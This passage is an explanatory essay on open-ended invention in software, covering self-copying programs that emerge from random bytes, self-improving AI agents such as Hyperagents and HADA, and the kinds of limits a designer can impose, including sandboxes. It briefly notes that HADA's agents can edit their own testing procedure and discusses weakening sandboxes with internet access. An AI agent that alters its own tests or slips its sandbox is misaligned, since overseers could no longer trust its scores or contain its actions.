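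But physics is a much richer core than most software. According to Taylor, the possibilities that life came to use were "always there" in physics and chemistry. A physical part has mechanical, electrical and chemical properties all at once, while a number stored in `price` has no such hidden properties. A structure that evolved for one purpose can therefore turn out to serve another. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew. In one of Taylor's engineering examples, the designers tried to evolve an oscillator, which produces its own regular signal, but the circuit became a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

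Software can produce surprising patterns even when its code is fixed. In the Game of Life, an example Stepney and Beslon use in *Open-Endedness*, cells on a grid are alive or dead and follow fixed rules. Moving patterns called gliders appear, though nothing in the code describes a glider. Stepney and Beslon nevertheless doubt that such a program can keep producing new kinds of things, because its code cannot use them directly. They suggest that a simulator may need to detect a new pattern and write new code for it. This objection is less convincing where patterns can use one another. People have built working computers out of gliders without changing the underlying code, although they designed those computers by hand.

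If a system can rewrite everything, its outputs may always be new but impossible to learn from, like the television with unrelated channels. Similarly, Christen kept one layer fixed so that observers could tell what a new piece of code was for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related tension in AI agents, where fixed algorithms limit how far agents can improve themselves, but more open-ended methods make it harder to keep the improvement from degenerating.

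### Self-copying programs from random bytes

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) tested whether self-copying programs would arise from random data. Tierra, by contrast, began with a self-copying program that Ray had written.

The researchers adapted Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language, so that code and data share the same memory. Their version has ten instructions, which move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and form loops. The other 246 byte values do nothing when executed, so a random 64-byte program contains two or three instructions on average. The experiment works as follows:

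1. Fill 2<sup>17</sup> (131,072) programs with 64 random bytes each.
2. Pick two programs at random and join them into a single strip of 128 bytes.
3. Run the strip until it ends or the interpreter has read 2<sup>13</sup> (8,192) characters. The code may overwrite any part of the strip, including itself.
4. Cut the strip in half and return both halves to the population.

Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds, even though no evaluator scored the programs. To trace copies in one run, the researchers gave a unique tag to each of the roughly 8 million starting bytes and to each byte that a mutation later introduced. Without a takeover, the number of different tags falls to about 3 million and stays there, because mutations add new tags about as fast as accidental copying removes old ones. When a self-copying program appeared, the number dropped suddenly and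 a few tags came to dominate. One self-copying program read the same forwards and backwards, so copying itself in reverse still produced an exact copy.

Self-copiers also arose when the researchers switched off random mutation, so the programs' changes to themselves and one another were enough to produce them. Similar results appeared with versions of the language Forth and the instruction sets of two real processors, the Z80 and the Intel 8080.

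Self-copying programs did not appear in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that subtracts one number from another and may then jump. SUBLEQ can express any computation, and people can write self-copying programs in it, but the shortest are considerably longer than in the other languages. A language can therefore allow an invention that a search fails to find. Random search alone sometimes succeeds, though. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza found self-copying programs that way in Lisp, another programming language.

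The interpreter, the length of the programs and the way they met all stayed fixed. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with the system of Nils Barricelli, an early researcher in artificial life, in which the rules of interaction could themselves be defined. Self-copying still emerged with the fixed interpreter, but a stricter limit on transition would have prevented it. If bytes that a program had written could never run, each copy would have remained inert data. A limit on place that confined each program's writes to its own 64 bytes would also have prevented copying. Tierra avoided that problem by letting each program write to memory reserved for its offspring.

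The appearance of self-copying programs is a striking novelty, but it does not show that the system would keep producing new behaviour. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw more complex behaviour after these programs took over, but only over a limited number of rounds.

### Editing the procedure that makes improvements

*Hyperagents* (2026) applies the argument against fixed parts to AI agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a hand-designed step to choose what to improve, and it relies on better coding agents also being better at improving themselves. Even if that holds for programming, an agent that gets better at marking essays will not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

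A hyperagent combines the agent that does the task with the agent that makes the changes, and it may edit either part. If the procedure for making changes is fixed, the tenth change comes from the same method as the first. A hyperagent could use its first change to improve how it diagnoses failures, then use the better method for the next nine. The system still uses an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

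In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) credit Hyperagents with gains on several kinds of task and call the system fully open-ended. Those gains do not show that it is open-ended, because a system can improve for a while and then stop. The earlier results from the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² also differ on whether improved agents are better at making further improvements.

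Yu and colleagues built a similar system, HADA, which designs programs that learn how to solve optimisation problems, such as finding the lowest value of a complicated function. A task agent edits the program. A hyper agent edits the task agent's instructions and its own. After each round, HADA trains and tests the new program and gives it this score:

score = (starting value − final value) / (starting value − best possible value)

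If the search starts at 100, the best possible value is 0 and the program reaches 20, the score is 0.8.

Over 100 rounds, HADA turned a simple starting program into programs that beat the best human-designed methods on three types of problem. Yu and colleagues report improvements of 121.7% for problems with one objective, 114.7% for problems with constraints and 104.3% for problems with several objectives. These comparisons show the whole system worked well, but they do not isolate the benefit of letting the hyper agent edit itself. The project that the agents edit includes its own testing procedure, so a careful user would repeat the final test with a copy the agents cannot edit.

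### Four things a limit can restrict

"Fixed" can mean several things, with very different consequences for invention. The shop's pricing code could be subject to any of these limits:

| What is limited | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| What the code can express | Formulas may contain only arithmetic | A discount for buying more than three items is impossible |
| What the search can reach | Each change replaces one word, and every version must work | The discount is possible, but the search may never find it |
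| What the code can affect | The code runs without access to files or the network | The discount is possible, but the code cannot respond to rivals' current prices |
| What earns a good score | Profit on last year's orders | The search may discard a discount that would attract new customers |

Only limits on expression make an idea impossible to write down, so a designer who wants novelty should be most reluctant to impose them. The designer can often restrict the code's effects instead. For example, the shop could let its pricing code use conditions, loops and its own functions, but run it in a sandbox and accept only a price as output. A separate program would check that price before charging anyone. This allows far more formulas than an arithmetic-only rule and still protects the order database.

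Allowing the code to express more does not guarantee that a search will find anything useful among the new possibilities, as SUBLEQ shows. Better ways of changing the code can help the search without changing the limits, and so can an archive that keeps unfinished or lower-scoring versions.

The best strategy can keep changing even when the scoring method is fixed. In AlphaGo's training, the rule for deciding who won never changed, but the opponents kept improving, so a strategy that once won could later lose. Banzhaf and colleagues similarly argue that evolution with an explicit score can still be open-ended if organisms affect one another's results. The shop could test each new formula against rival shops whose prices also adapt, while preventing changes to the program that calculates the profit.

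Limits on effects are harder to reconcile with open-endedness when an invention depends on contact with the outside world. The evolved radio would have failed in a shielded room. Taylor suggests letting programs use the internet, so that trading programs, for example, could find new sources of data themselves, but this would weaken a sandbox. A partial solution is to have a separate program download outside information and pass it in as data. The code inside the sandbox then has new material but no direct way to send messages or change anything outside. It also cannot run experiments on the world, which rules out some discoveries while the limit is in place.
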